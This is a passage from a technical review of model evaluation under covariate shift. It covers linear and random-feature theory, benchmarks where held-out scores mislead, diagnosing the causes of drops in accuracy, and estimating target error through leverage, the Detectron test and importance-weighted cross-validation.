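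These results assume that the features' total variance is the same in source and target, which excludes the basic case where one feature varies more and the others stay the same. Tripuraneni and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that analysts commonly standardise features and that many networks contain normalisation layers. But correctly standardising new cases, using the training sample's statistics, doesn't remove an increase in a feature's variance. Layer normalisation comes closer to meeting the assumption because it rescales each case by that case's own values.

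*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021), a longer version of the work, drops the assumption and reports exceptions. Bias can rise as the model grows when the total variance changes and the units are nonlinear.

Tripuraneni and colleagues appear to disagree with Mallinar and colleagues about shifts that move variance into the strong directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues class these shifts as easy, but in Mallinar and colleagues' approximations for a severely overparameterized model, they raise the error. The two accounts emphasise different parts of the error. Mallinar and colleagues concentrate on absorbed noise. In the random-feature setting of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true coefficients are equally large on average in every direction, so the model misses real signal in the weak ones, and an easy shift makes that signal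 matter less. Tripuraneni and colleagues also show that with enough noise an easier shift can raise the total error. For ReLU units and a signal with variance one, their guarantee that easier shifts give lower error holds only up to a noise variance of about 0.36.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, describe when benign overfitting survives a shift. They allow any target covariance matrix, so source and target need not have the same principal directions. Their bound on the estimation error again has one term for the strong directions and one for the weak directions. The average variance ratio over the strong directions replaces $a$, and an average over the weak directions, weighted toward those with more source variance, replaces $b$.

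The error shrinks at the same rate as without a shift if four conditions hold. The strong directions must widen by at most a constant factor. The true signal must lie mainly in those directions. The overall size of the weak directions must be about the same in the target as in the source, or smaller. Finally, the source must have a large effective number of weak directions, though the target's weak variance may be concentrated in a few, provided its overall size is small.

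An example based on theirs shows what happens when the variance of the weak directions grows too much. Suppose the source has 10,000 cases, a few strong directions with variance one, and 100 weak directions with variance 0.01. In the target, every direction has variance one, so the weak directions have a target-to-source variance ratio of 100. With a ridge penalty that halves the coefficients in the weak directions, the estimation error is about 0.25 times the noise variance on the target and 0.0025 times the noise variance on the source.

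Tang and colleagues construct an example in which the weak directions become more numerous and weaker as the sample grows. With a penalty that keeps pace, the target error never falls to zero. They prove that no ridge penalty can make the error fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$, because a small penalty leaves too much noise in the weak coefficients and a large one removes too much signal from the strong ones. Principal component regression, which fits only the strongest directions, achieves a rate of $1/n$ in the same example when the weak directions have no effect on the outcome.

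In the linear accounts, a larger effective number of weak directions protects only against shifts in those directions. In Mallinar and colleagues' approximations, target error still vanishes if $b$ grows more slowly than $R/n$, so a larger $R$ allows a larger shift in the weak directions. The corresponding limit for $a$ is $n/k$, which does not depend on $R$. If a feature that already varies a lot in the source varies much more in the target, adding weak features will not help.

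### Nonlinear networks

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that a nonlinear model can overfit benignly on the source but have substantial error on the target. Their model uses ReLU units with fixed random weights, and the true function need not be linear. The shift adds an independent random amount to each case's features, and the outcome follows the same function of the shifted features. As the sample grows, the excess error on the source tends to zero, but under the worst shift they allow, the excess error on the target stays above a positive constant.

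This agrees with the linear theory, because the worst shift is severe. Hao and colleagues say their assumptions allow the strong directions to widen by a factor that grows like $n/k$, which is exactly the rate at which $a\,k/n$ stops vanishing. Part of their lower bound is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of units, so widening the network reduces that part. Averaging several independently initialised networks has a similar effect, although the gain disappears once each network is very wide. Neither method removes all of the error, since their upper bound also has terms that do not depend on width.

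Real shifts do affect strong directions. Hao and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet18 to compare the features of photographs with those of clip art, sketches and other drawings in the DomainNet image collection. The variances of the features differed markedly between photographs and drawings, with notable changes in several of the strongest directions.

The simulations are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem. Wider networks and averaging lowered target error over 500 repetitions, but the simulations used 40 training cases and 40 input features. The theorem requires the number of features to be at least the fourth power of the number of cases, or 2.56 million for 40 cases. The noise also had a standard deviation of only 0.005, so failure to reproduce the true function, rather than memorised noise, probably caused much of the target error.

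*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives exact formulas for the shifted error of random feature regression under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradual training. The formulas also cover models whose training stops before they fit every outcome. The model is still linear, because its features are random linear combinations of the inputs.

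*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) studies networks that learn the weights of their units and have few input features. Some earlier interpolating models in this setting showed tempered overfitting, in which the excess error stays proportional to the noise. The paper shows that, from a suitable starting point, gradient flow can lead a network to fit every noisy outcome while its excess error stays below a chosen tolerance. The guarantee assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, so that every case is equally far from the centre. It would not cover a target whose features vary more widely.

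## How often held-out scores mislead on real data

Researchers test held-out scores on real data by dividing a dataset along some variable, such as temperature or date, or by collecting a second dataset elsewhere. They then compare the held-out score with the error on the new data, and check whether the model with the best held-out score is still the best. In the studies below, held-out scores were usually poor estimates of the error after a shift, but were sometimes still a sound basis for choosing a model. These studies can't establish an overall failure rate, because the researchers chose the datasets and shifts instead of sampling them from practice.

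### An engineering benchmark

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, published in October 2026, tests 12 prediction methods on seven public engineering datasets. Each method gives intervals that should contain the true outcome 95 per cent of the time. A method's coverage is the share of outcomes that its intervals actually contain.

The researchers split each dataset in three ways. The first is an ordinary random split. The second, a soft shift, makes high values of one variable rarer in the source than in the target, though both still cover the same range. On most datasets, a case one standard deviation above the average has an 18 per cent chance of entering the source, compared with 82 per cent for a case one standard deviation below. The third is a hard shift, where the target contains conditions that are rare or absent in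 the source. The table describes the hard shifts and shows how much the typical prediction error grew compared with the random split, as a median across the 11 methods that always give an interval.

| Outcome | Source | Target | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4 times |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 times |
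| Carbon monoxide level | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 times |
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old | 3.6 times |
| Heating load of buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6 times |
| Wear of a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70 times |

On the random split, average coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Four conformal methods, which set the width of their intervals using errors on held-out source cases, did best, covering at least 0.946 of outcomes on every dataset. Under the soft shift, average coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, but most methods covered 0.05 to 0.10 less in their worst subgroup. On three datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable, so coverage can be worst for the cases that are rarest in the source.

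Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The twelfth, a conformal method that weights source cases by their similarity to the target, gave no interval for 85 per cent of target cases on average. Coverage tended to fall most where prediction error grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets, so the intervals failed largely because the predictions at their centres had become less accurate.

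Decision trees predict a constant beyond the last value at which they split the data. In the buildings data, two tree-based methods therefore predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40 per cent glazing, the same as they had learned for 25 per cent, while the observed average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' prediction intervals covered between 2 and 4 per cent of the outcomes there. Conformal calibration could not correct the intervals, because it measured the methods' errors at levels of glazing where the predictions were accurate.

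On the carbon monoxide data, coverage fell at the start of winter and stayed low. For a Gaussian process, which predicts from nearby training cases and widens its intervals away from them, monthly coverage was between 0.69 and 0.74 from December to March. All four methods examined this way had covered 0.93 to 0.97 of the held-out hours from before December, so held-out validation did not predict the drop.

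### Tuning on source data

The same benchmark also tests choices between models. The researchers tuned each method's settings on source data alone, as an analyst would have to before use, and compared the tuned version with the default. They scored each version by the width of its intervals plus a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them. Eight methods, seven datasets and five repetitions gave 280 comparisons for each kind of split.

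| Split | Rank correlation between gain on source validation and gain on test data | Tuned version beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

The soft shift lowered the coverage of several methods but did not make tuning less useful. Under the hard shift, gains on source validation did not detectably predict gains on the target. The fair comparison for the 0.04 is the 0.33 from the random split, because source validation predicted gains only moderately well even without a shift.

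An average effect near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, a function that determines how quickly a training case's influence fades with distance. Choosing the kernel on source data raised the coverage of the conformal Gaussian process from 0.25 to 0.72 on the buildings data, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.54 on the ship data. The source data had no cases that could show which kernel would suit the new range.

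The researchers also found no method that consistently ranked above the others under the hard shift. This is weak evidence that the shift disrupted the ranking, because they found no consistent ranking on the random split either, and seven datasets are too few to detect a modestly consistent one.

### When a shift changes the order of candidates

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how well the ranking of candidate models holds after a shift on tasks from computational biology. They ran 20 or 30 repetitions per task, training 48 neural networks with different settings in each. They then calculated the rank correlation between the networks' errors on the validation data and on the target data.

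| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Properties of molecules, five splits | 0.44 to 0.77 |
| Response of cancer cells to new drugs | 0.19 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic core of proteins | −0.10 |

In one of the molecular tasks, validation would have given a misleading estimate of the error but still helped to choose a model. The validation molecules shared core structures, called scaffolds, with the training molecules, while the target molecules had different ones. The rank correlation was still 0.72. The network that validation chose had a mean absolute error of 0.650 on the new scaffolds, 14 per cent higher than the 0.568 in the version with a random split. But its advantage over a network picked at random from the 48 was 0.023, almost the same as the 0.022 on the random split.

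The results differed on the protein tasks. In the hydrophobic core task, the networks trained on the less functional half of a set of protein variants and then predicted the more functional half (the target). The network with the best validation score had a squared error of 22.92 on the target, well above the 20.58 of the best of the 48 networks. Networks chosen by validation also ranked the target variants hardly better than randomly chosen networks did, with average correlations of 0.320 and 0.312.

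In the amylase task, some networks had collapsed during training and predicted nearly the same value for every variant. They scored badly on validation but well on the target. With them included, the rank correlation between validation and target performance was −0.75, a selection reversal like the one in the five-feature example. Even after Nagarsekar and colleagues removed them, in 18 of 20 repetitions no remaining network beat predicting the training average.

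Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped to replace validation in such cases with a measurement of the trained network. They tried the curvature of the training loss and an easier-to-compute measure based on the network's internal activations. The activation measure was related to the gap between training and target error on most tasks, but selecting networks by it did not reliably give better ones. Target error is the sum of training error and this gap, so a network with a small gap can still have a large target error. On the hydrophobic core task, combining the activation measure with the validation score made the choice significantly worse.

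### Choosing with shifted validation data

Another remedy is to validate on data that already differ from the source. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, compared several rules for choosing among training methods meant to make models robust. These methods included adding random noise to the inputs during training, training on small input changes chosen to harm the model's performance most, and combinations of methods.

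In the image task, the networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and the target pictures had artificial corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. The preference task used a reward model, which scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model towards responses people prefer. The reward model learned from pairs in which people had chosen the more helpful response, while the target pairs recorded which response people found less harmful. The error is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the wrong response the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5.

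| Validation data | Images, one method | Images, combination | Preferences, one method | Preferences, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.474 |
| Other kinds of corruption | 0.167 | 0.148 | | |
| Labelled target data | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.386 | 0.321 |

Without any robust method, the errors were 0.251 and 0.490, so choosing by source validation reduced them very little. Validating on other kinds of corruption gave most of the improvement that labelled target data would have. The rule in the last row is only a reference, because it requires outcomes from the target.

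Source validation failed mainly at choosing between methods. In one comparison, Hanselle and colleagues fixed the method in advance and used source validation only to set its strength. Training on harmful changes then gave an error of 0.195 on the corrupted images, and adding input noise gave 0.388 on the preference pairs, almost as good as the 0.386 from tuning the noise strength on target data. When they used source validation to choose the method too, with both of these methods available, the selected configurations had errors of 0.244 on the images and 0.480 on the preference pairs.

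Shifted validation data do not always help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to recognise attributes such as shape and colour, then tested them on combinations missing from the training data. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue spheres might have to recognise a blue cube. They compared rules for deciding which stage of training to keep, using more than 3,600 training runs.

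Choosing by accuracy on held-out images of familiar combinations gave a test accuracy 9.26 percentage points below the best the network reached at any stage. Choosing by accuracy on a held-out combination did slightly worse, 9.97 points below the best. The shifted validation set contained only one combination, which may have been a poor guide to the others. Hanselle and colleagues, by contrast, validated on three whole groups of corruptions.

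The difference in accuracy between the two rules is also small compared with how far both fell short of the best training stage in hindsight. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the best stage in hindsight benefits from chance fluctuations in test accuracy. This experiment supports source validation as the better of two imperfect ways to decide when to stop training, but it does not test the choice between different kinds of model.

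### Medical images from other hospitals

Input shifts occur naturally in medical imaging because hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained networks to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and lesions in photographs of skin. They scored the outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for perfect overlap with an expert's outline and 0 for no overlap.

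Scores on source data were again a poor guide to how high scores would be on data from elsewhere. The U-Net, a conventional network, averaged 0.880 on two polyp test sets from its training sources but scored 0.738 and 0.632 on two collections from other sources.

The evidence that validation scores mislead the choice of settings is weaker. In five of six searches over settings such as the learning rate, the validation choice was not the best on at least one outside dataset, but chance alone can put another setting slightly ahead on one of several datasets. Kutlusan and Li found that repeating a run with identical settings could change the score by as much as 0.013, which is more than some of the margins they report for the better settings, such as 0.008 and 0.009. In one search, the validation choice also had the highest average score across the three outside polyp datasets, at 0.757 against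 0.744 for the runner-up.

The choice between kinds of model had larger consequences. Besides U-Nets trained from scratch, Kutlusan and Li adapted DINOv2, a network that had already learned from 142 million unlabelled pictures. The results for breast ultrasound show a clear selection reversal:

| Model | Validation images | First outside dataset | Second outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with residual connections | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
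| Adapted DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

Anyone choosing by validation score would have picked the U-Net, which scored 0.067 lower than the adapted network on one outside dataset and 0.107 lower on the other. The validation set had only 54 images and each score comes from a single training run, so the U-Net's lead on the source data may be noise. Its deficits on the two outside datasets are at least five times the run-to-run difference of 0.013. The adapted network also beat both kinds of U-Net on all six outside polyp and skin datasets, although one of the polyp datasets duplicates images from another.

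This and the results of Hanselle and colleagues suggest that source validation is safer for tuning one kind of model than for choosing between kinds. Models of the same kind tend to respond similarly to a shift. The kernel results from the engineering benchmark are an exception, because a single setting determined how the model behaved outside the range of the source data.

### Accuracy on the line

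In 2021, researchers reported that, across many models, accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data often have a nearly linear relationship, which became known as "accuracy on the line". Where this pattern holds and the line slopes upward, the model with the best source accuracy is also close to the best on the shifted data, even if every model has lost accuracy. The earlier retests of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers fit this pattern, as does the linear relation that Tripuraneni and colleagues proved for random feature models.

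Later work found exceptions. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data were strongly correlated, and others in which they were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. It concludes that a validation set from a different distribution is not, in general, a reliable way to select a model. The molecular and protein tasks show both patterns within one study.

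The strength of the correlation between held-out scores and scores on shifted data depends on which models are plotted. If the models range from very poor to very good, the points can lie close to a line even when the few best models, the only ones an analyst would consider, rank differently on the shifted data.

A few labels from the target data can often be enough to choose between models. Kay and colleagues developed a method that uses disagreements between candidate classifiers to select the most informative cases for a person to label. Across 26 tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80 per cent of the time. Estimating the chosen model's accuracy precisely would take more labels.

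### Finding the cause of a drop

*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a flexible model can perform worse than a linear one even when there is no estimation error and the features do not change. In its setting, the relation between features and outcome has a linear part that stays the same and a curved part that changes between source and target.

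For example, suppose the feature $x$ is standard normal in both distributions, and the true relation is $x+0.1(x^2-1)$ in the source and $x+0.04(x^2-1)$ in the target. A quadratic model that has learned the source relation perfectly has zero excess error in the source, while the line $x$ has 0.02. In the target, the quadratic's excess error is 0.0072 and the line's is 0.0032. The line does better in the target whenever the coefficient of $x^2-1$ there is less than half its source value.

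Training on more source data and refitting the same kind of model on target data, two of the simulation's controls, also help to find the cause of a drop in performance on real data. The next table applies them to three models, each fitted to 200 source cases with a noise variance of one. The feature is standard normal in the source, and its standard deviation triples in the target. The first two rows use the earlier examples, a cubic fitted to a straight-line relation and a line fitted to a slight curve. In the third row, the relation is a line whose slope falls from 1 in the source to 0.5 in the target.

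| Main cause | Excess error, source | Excess error, target | Target, with 20,000 source cases | Target, refitted on 200 target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 0.02 | 8.58 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Misspecification | 0.03 | 2.31 | 2.26 | 1.7 |
| Concept shift | 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 0.01 |

Adding source data removes only the estimation error. Refitting also removes the error from concept shift but helps much less with misspecification. An analyst who cannot obtain more source data can instead train on half of the existing data, which should roughly double the excess error on the target if estimation error dominates.

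In the engineering benchmark, the researchers split five of the seven datasets by a variable that is also a model input. This rules out concept shift, because such a split cannot change the relation between inputs and outcome. The tree-based methods' frozen predictions on the buildings data are due to the model form, so more buildings with up to 25 per cent glazing would not correct them. Refitting on buildings with 40 per cent glazing probably would, because a tree can learn a new constant. The result would then resemble the concept-shift row of the table, and only the design of the split rules out concept shift. For the other methods, estimation error and misspecification both remain possible, because the benchmark includes neither a refit nor a series of sample sizes.

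In the jet engine and carbon monoxide data, the relation between the features and the target does change. New faults change what the engine's sensor readings imply about its remaining life, and winter conditions and ageing change how the gas sensors respond. A covariate shift may add to the loss. At most 1.6 per cent of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range of any one feature, but combinations of feature values can still be new.

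Camposampiero and colleagues can exclude concept shift, because the same rule assigns the labels in training and testing. Ordinary overfitting is also unlikely, because the labels contain hardly any noise and almost every network was perfect when trained on all the combinations. When some combinations are missing, the training data do not determine what a network should predict for them, much as the separate effects of two features cannot be learned from data in which they are always equal. More pictures of familiar combinations would not solve this problem. A network design that processes the attributes partly separately raised accuracy by about 23 per cent over the baselines.

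In the image task of Hanselle and colleagues, concept shift is unlikely to be the main cause because each corrupted picture keeps its original label. But corruption can erase details, so even the best possible model may make more errors. Training on corrupted pictures would show how many more. In the preference task, concept shift is a serious possibility because a detailed answer to a dangerous question might win a comparison on helpfulness but lose one on harmlessness. If so, refitting the model on harmlessness comparisons would lower the error, but adding more helpfulness comparisons would not.

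Kutlusan and Li tested for overfitting by cutting a U-Net to a quarter of its parameters and training it on 326 polyp images. Its Dice score fell from 0.795 to 0.779 on source images and from 0.585 to 0.565 on outside images, which they take as evidence against overfitting. The test is not decisive, because a smaller network also loses some ability to represent real patterns. As the polyp training set grew from 130 to 1,305 images, the gap by which the U-Net trailed the adapted network on outside data shrank from 0.191 to 0.066. Estimation error would produce this pattern, but the gap compares two models and does not measure the U-Net's own excess error. On breast ultrasound, four times as many images reduced the gap only from 0.104 to 0.087. Experts at different hospitals may also draw outlines differently, which would be a concept shift that refitting on each hospital's own images would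 help reveal.

The biological tasks rule out the fewest alternative explanations. On the molecular tasks, the features record only which fragments a molecule contains, so the same fragments may go with different properties in molecules with new scaffolds. The hydrophobic core task splits the variants by their measured outcome, which is not a pure covariate shift because two variants with identical features could fall on different sides of the split. The networks that did best on the target data for this task were typically four times as wide as those selected by validation, and less regularised. If absorbed noise were the main problem, smaller or more regularised networks should have done better. Yet choosing the smallest network also did better than selecting by validation, so no simple account based on model size fits the results.

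## Estimating target error from unlabelled inputs

The features of new cases are often known before their outcomes. The estate agent can list the floor area of every house for sale in the city before any of them sells. The agent can then compare these floor areas with those on the estate, calculate how much coefficient error adds to each prediction, or reweight the errors on held-out estate sales to match the city's mix of floor areas.

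### Comparing the feature distributions

The simplest check is to estimate each feature's variance ratio by dividing its variance among the new cases by its variance among the training cases. With 50 training cases and 200 new ones, the estimate for a normally distributed feature whose true ratio is one falls between about 0.65 and 1.6 in 95 per cent of samples. This is precise enough for the 20-feature example, where a ratio of 1.6 in one feature adds only 0.02 to target error. A ratio of 25 would be obvious from a few dozen new cases.

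Checking variances one by one misses changes in correlation. In the earlier two-feature example, both variances stay at one while the correlation falls from 0.99 to zero, and target error triples. To catch this, the analyst can use the covariance matrices to find the weighted combination of features whose variance grew by the largest factor. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q$, which is 100 in this example.

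With many features and few cases, the largest estimated ratio is high even without a shift. For 20 features, 50 training cases and 200 new ones, it usually exceeds 5. This is partly a real problem for the model, because some combination of features varied little in the training sample and the model estimated its effect poorly. To check for a shift, the analyst can compare this ratio with the same ratio calculated for held-out source cases.

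The means and covariances of the features are enough to calculate the average estimation error of a correct linear model, but not of other models. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source, and standard normal in the target. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 in both. A straight line has the same average estimation error on both, but the coefficient of a squared term cannot be determined from the source data, because the square is always 1 there.

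An analyst can use a classifier to look for any kind of difference between the source and target inputs. The analyst labels each case as source or target, trains the classifier on part of the combined data and tests it on the rest. If it does better than guessing, the distributions differ. Some classifiers miss certain differences. For example, a logistic regression cannot detect a pure change in variance unless its inputs include the squares of the features as well as the features themselves. With equal numbers of source and target cases, the best possible classifier reaches 82 per cent accuracy when one normal feature has a variance ratio of 25.

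The classifier's accuracy does not measure how much the shift increases the prediction model's error. In the 20-feature example, the classifier would be equally accurate whether the prediction model had 50 training cases or 1,000, but the shift adds 0.83 to the model's error with 50 cases and 0.025 with 1,000.

A classifier trained to tell source cases from target cases can also miss a harmful shift that affects few cases. Suppose 99 per cent of target cases follow the source distribution, but one feature has a standard deviation of 50 in the other 1 per cent. The feature's overall variance ratio is about 26, and the model with 50 training cases has a target error of 2.55. But no classifier can separate source from target with more than 50.5 per cent accuracy, and it would take tens of thousands of test cases to distinguish that from guessing.

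### Why a detectable shift can be harmless

Any difference between two distributions becomes detectable with enough cases, however little it affects the model. Suppose the 20-feature model has 10,000 training cases, and one feature's variance is 1.1 times as large in 10,000 new cases. The change is nearly five standard errors from zero, but it raises the excess error only from 0.00200 to 0.00201. A shift that lowers the error can be just as easy to detect.

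Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, note that developers often design models to tolerate certain changes in the inputs. For example, a convolutional network can recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and training on altered copies of the data can make a model insensitive to other changes. A test that uses only the inputs would still detect a shift when these changes occur.

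Some tests compare the model's outputs on source and target cases. Ginsberg and colleagues describe earlier work that tested each of an image classifier's output probabilities separately and detected several artificial shifts, such as crops and rotations, from about 200 cases. But different inputs can produce the same outputs, so these tests can miss harmful shifts. For example, if a regression wrongly gives a feature a coefficient of zero, more variation in that feature increases the model's errors without changing its predictions.

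### A test for harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues proposed the Detectron, which tests whether the training data determine the model's predictions on the new cases. If another model of the same kind can do equally well on source data but make different predictions on the new cases, the training data give little reason to trust either model on those cases.

The test takes a classifier already in use, and the analyst trains a second one of the same type to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the original on the new, unlabelled cases. With $m$ new cases, each disagreement has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than classifying one more training case correctly. The analyst then trains further classifiers to disagree with the original on the cases where all the earlier ones agreed with it.

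The test statistic is the share of new cases with at least one disagreement. Because flexible classifiers can disagree on some cases even without a shift, the analyst repeats the procedure on unseen source cases and checks whether disagreement is significantly higher on the target. In experiments on images and tabular data, Ginsberg and colleagues found that the test outperformed existing methods, particularly with as few as ten new cases.

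The proof that excess disagreement implies a covariate shift requires measuring disagreement on target cases that the second classifier was not trained on. The practical version trains and measures on the same target cases to avoid splitting a small sample, so the proof does not directly cover it.

Disagreement can also be low when every well-fitting model makes the same mistake. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a slight curve, 20,000 source cases determine the line almost exactly, so every line that fits the source well makes nearly the same predictions on the target, but the excess error there is 2.26.

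More recent methods try to estimate the loss of accuracy as well as detect it. Zuo and Wang cite a 2024 method by Deng and Zheng that creates many artificially shifted datasets and measures a classifier's accuracy on each. The method then learns to predict that accuracy from statistics of the dataset. How well it predicts depends on how closely the artificial shifts resemble the real one.

For least squares, the possible disagreement has an exact formula. If the coefficients can change only enough to raise the sum of squared training errors by one noise variance above its minimum, the largest squared change in a new case's prediction is the noise variance times the case's leverage. A 200-square-metre house in the city has a leverage of about 12, so a line that fits the estate's sales almost as well as the least-squares line can predict a price for that house about 100,000 euros higher or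 lower.

### Leverage of new cases

To calculate the leverage of a new case, the analyst needs only its features and the training features. If the noise variance is constant, a simple estimate of the average squared error on $m$ new cases is

$$\hat\sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}x_j^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the usual estimate of the noise variance, the sum of squared training residuals divided by $n-k$, where $k$ includes any intercept. The sum in the formula is the total of the new cases' leverages. Their average reflects changes in means, variances and correlations together, weighting each change by its effect on the model's error.

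In the 20-feature example with 50 training cases, leverage averages 0.69 for held-out source cases and 1.52 for target cases when one variance ratio is 25. The estimates of squared error therefore correctly average 1.69 and 2.52. Individual estimates are less precise, because fitting 20 coefficients to 50 cases leaves the noise variance estimate accurate only to within about 26 per cent.

Leverage gives the error averaged over possible draws of the training noise. Like a cross-validation score, it cannot show whether a particular model's coefficients are more or less accurate than average.

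Rohlfs extends the estimate to noise whose variance differs from case to case. The prediction for new case $j$ is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, in which outcome $i$ has the weight $h_{ji}=x_j^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$. Let $e_i$ be the residual of training case $i$ and $h_i$ its leverage. The estimated average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_{ji}+h_{ji}^2\bigr)\frac{e_i^2}{1-h_i}$$

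As in PRESS, the division corrects for residuals that are too small. The term with $h_{ji}^2$ estimates the error that comes from the coefficients. The term with $h_{ji}$ estimates the new case's own noise variance. It is the prediction for that case from a regression of the corrected squared residuals on the features.

When the new cases have the same feature values as the training cases, the formula reduces to multiplying each squared residual by $(1+h_i)/(1-h_i)$. If every training case in the 20-feature example had the average leverage of 0.4, this would raise the training error from 0.60 to 1.40, the figure given earlier for fresh outcomes at the same feature values.

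Rohlfs assumes that the outcome is linear in the features, that the noise averages zero at every feature value, and that the noise is independent across cases. The noise variance must also be approximately linear in the features. Rohlfs considers only one population, but the formula also applies to new cases from another if the linear model is correct, because the derivation takes the new cases' feature values as given.

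### A worked case with a negative estimate

Suppose the agent has only four sales, two of 95-square-metre houses and two of 105-square-metre houses. With an intercept, the fitted line passes through the average price at each size. The residuals are 10,000 and −10,000 euros for the smaller houses, and 30,000 and −30,000 for the larger ones. Each training case has a leverage of 0.5, so the corrected squared residuals are 200 for the smaller houses and 1,800 for the larger ones, in squared thousands of euros.

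The agent wants to estimate the error for one house of 90 square metres and one of 110. Both have a leverage of 1.25.

| New house | Weight on each smaller house | Weight on each larger house | Estimated noise variance | Estimated coefficient error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m² | 0.75 | −0.25 | −600 | 450 | −150 |
| 110 m² | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2,600 | 2,050 | 4,650 |

For the larger house, the total corresponds to a typical error of about 68,000 euros. For the smaller house, the estimated squared error is negative, which is impossible. Prices scatter less for smaller houses in the training data, so the straight line for the noise variance falls below zero before it reaches 90 square metres.

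The average for the two houses is 2,250, the same as the constant-variance formula gives. Rohlfs found negative estimates for 8.6 per cent of simulated cases and 4.2 per cent of cases in the brain-scan data. Rohlfs recommends averaging over groups of cases with similar leverage. In the simulation, these averages tracked test error closely, even for cases with leverage above one. Rohlfs has published an R package, *moose*, that calculates the estimates.

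Averaging does not correct a wrong model of the noise. Because the predicted noise variance is linear in the features, its average over the new cases depends only on the features' mean. If outcomes are noisier at both extremes of a feature, and that feature varies more around the same mean in the new cases, the method will underestimate the noise.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation can estimate target error if it gives more weight to held-out cases that are more common in the target than in the source. This weighting goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which used it to fit models under covariate shift. When the model form is wrong, the best weight for each case in large samples is its target density divided by its source density. Sugiyama and colleagues applied the same weights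 to validation.

The analyst fits the models as in ordinary cross-validation, but multiplies the loss on each left-out case by its importance weight, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, before averaging. Here $q$ is the target density of the features and $p$ is the source density.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of source houses are small and 10 per cent are large, and a model has an average squared error of 1 on small houses and 9 on large ones. The unweighted score is 1.8. If the target houses are half small and half large, small houses get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and large houses get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted score is $0.9\times0.56\times1+0.1\times5\times9$, or 5.0, which is the error on the target.

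The same cancellation works for continuous features. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on a case with features $x$. Averaging the weighted loss over the source gives

$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss on the target. The step requires $\ell(x)$ to be the same in source and target, which is true under covariate shift. It also requires the source to include every kind of case that occurs in the target. The estate agent cannot meet the second condition because, with the city's floor areas spread evenly as before, fewer than one city house in 20 falls within the estate's range.

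Sugiyama and colleagues prove that, if the analyst knows the weights, leave-one-out weighted cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of target error for a model trained on $n-1$ cases. The proof holds for any type of model, fitting method or loss. In the 20-feature example with a variance ratio of 25, the expected score is 2.57, close to the target error of 2.52 for a model trained on all 50 cases.

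They tested the method by fitting straight lines to 150 cases from a curved relation. The source feature was normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. They also weighted the training cases, raising each weight to a power between zero and one, and chose the power by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. The best power in hindsight gave 0.069, of which 0.0625 was noise.

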